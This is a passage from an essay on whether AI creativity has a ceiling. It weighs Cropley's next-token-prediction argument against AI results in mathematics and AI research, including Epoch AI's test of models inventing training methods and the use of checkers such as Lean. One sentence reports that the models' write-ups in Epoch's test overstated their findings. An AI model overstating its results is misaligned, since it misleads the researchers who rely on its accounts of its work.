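Models have done much worse at some other kinds of research. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two of them to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. The models' write-ups also overstated their findings. Two newer models, which had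 already been exposed to the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

Epoch's test is good evidence against the idea that a model able to prove hard theorems can invent anything, but weaker evidence for a fixed ceiling. Epoch compared the models with one method that had worked, not with the many ideas that human researchers try and abandon. The test also complicates the division between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that it cannot. Researchers can measure whether a training method works, but each measurement requires an expensive experiment, while Lean can easily reject a faulty proof.

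Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, is far more alarmed than they are but draws a similar boundary. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

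A reliable test lets developers reward a model during training whenever its answer passes, and lets a program later discard the answers that fail. Fiction has no such test, so the mathematical results do not show that models can write original fiction at a professional level. Cropley may be right about the fiction that models write on their own.

AI discoveries in mathematics and computing do count against Cropley's explanation that the ceiling comes from next-token prediction. A model writes a proof one token at a time, just as it writes a poem, so a limit caused by next-token prediction should apply to both. If models are weaker at poetry because nobody can test a poem automatically, the weakness comes from how developers train models and select their outputs, and better judges of poetry could reduce it without a new architecture.

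### Does the ceiling apply to systems that search and check?

Cropley published his article before any of these results appeared. His stated scope suggests several defenses of his claim, but these are inferences, not replies he has made.

Cropley could exclude any result that had human help. This would exclude the Riemann proof, and perhaps the Hirsch disproof until OpenAI says more. The spanning tree algorithm would be harder to exclude unless stating the problem counts as help, but professional illustrators and engineers also work to other people's briefs.

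Cropley could also defend his claim by noting that it covers only current design principles and that OpenAI has not said how its internal model works. But Claude is a large language model, and Khanna and his co-authors used a publicly named model, so an unknown architecture is unlikely to explain all of the results.

Cropley has a stronger defence in his assumption of greedy decoding or simple sampling, which doesn't cover a system that tries many approaches, tests them and returns only what passes. But a checker such as Lean adds no ideas to a proof. It accepts or rejects the proof as written, so an accepted proof was just as original and correct before the check.

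That argument is weaker when the model can read the checker's error messages and try again. The model then calculates its next probabilities from text that includes those messages, so its later drafts depend on outside information. Cropley could say that this is no longer the "closed system" he analysed, but he would then be comparing a model without tools or feedback with people who have both. Mathematicians would also be unlikely to prove a famous conjecture without paper, books or colleagues.
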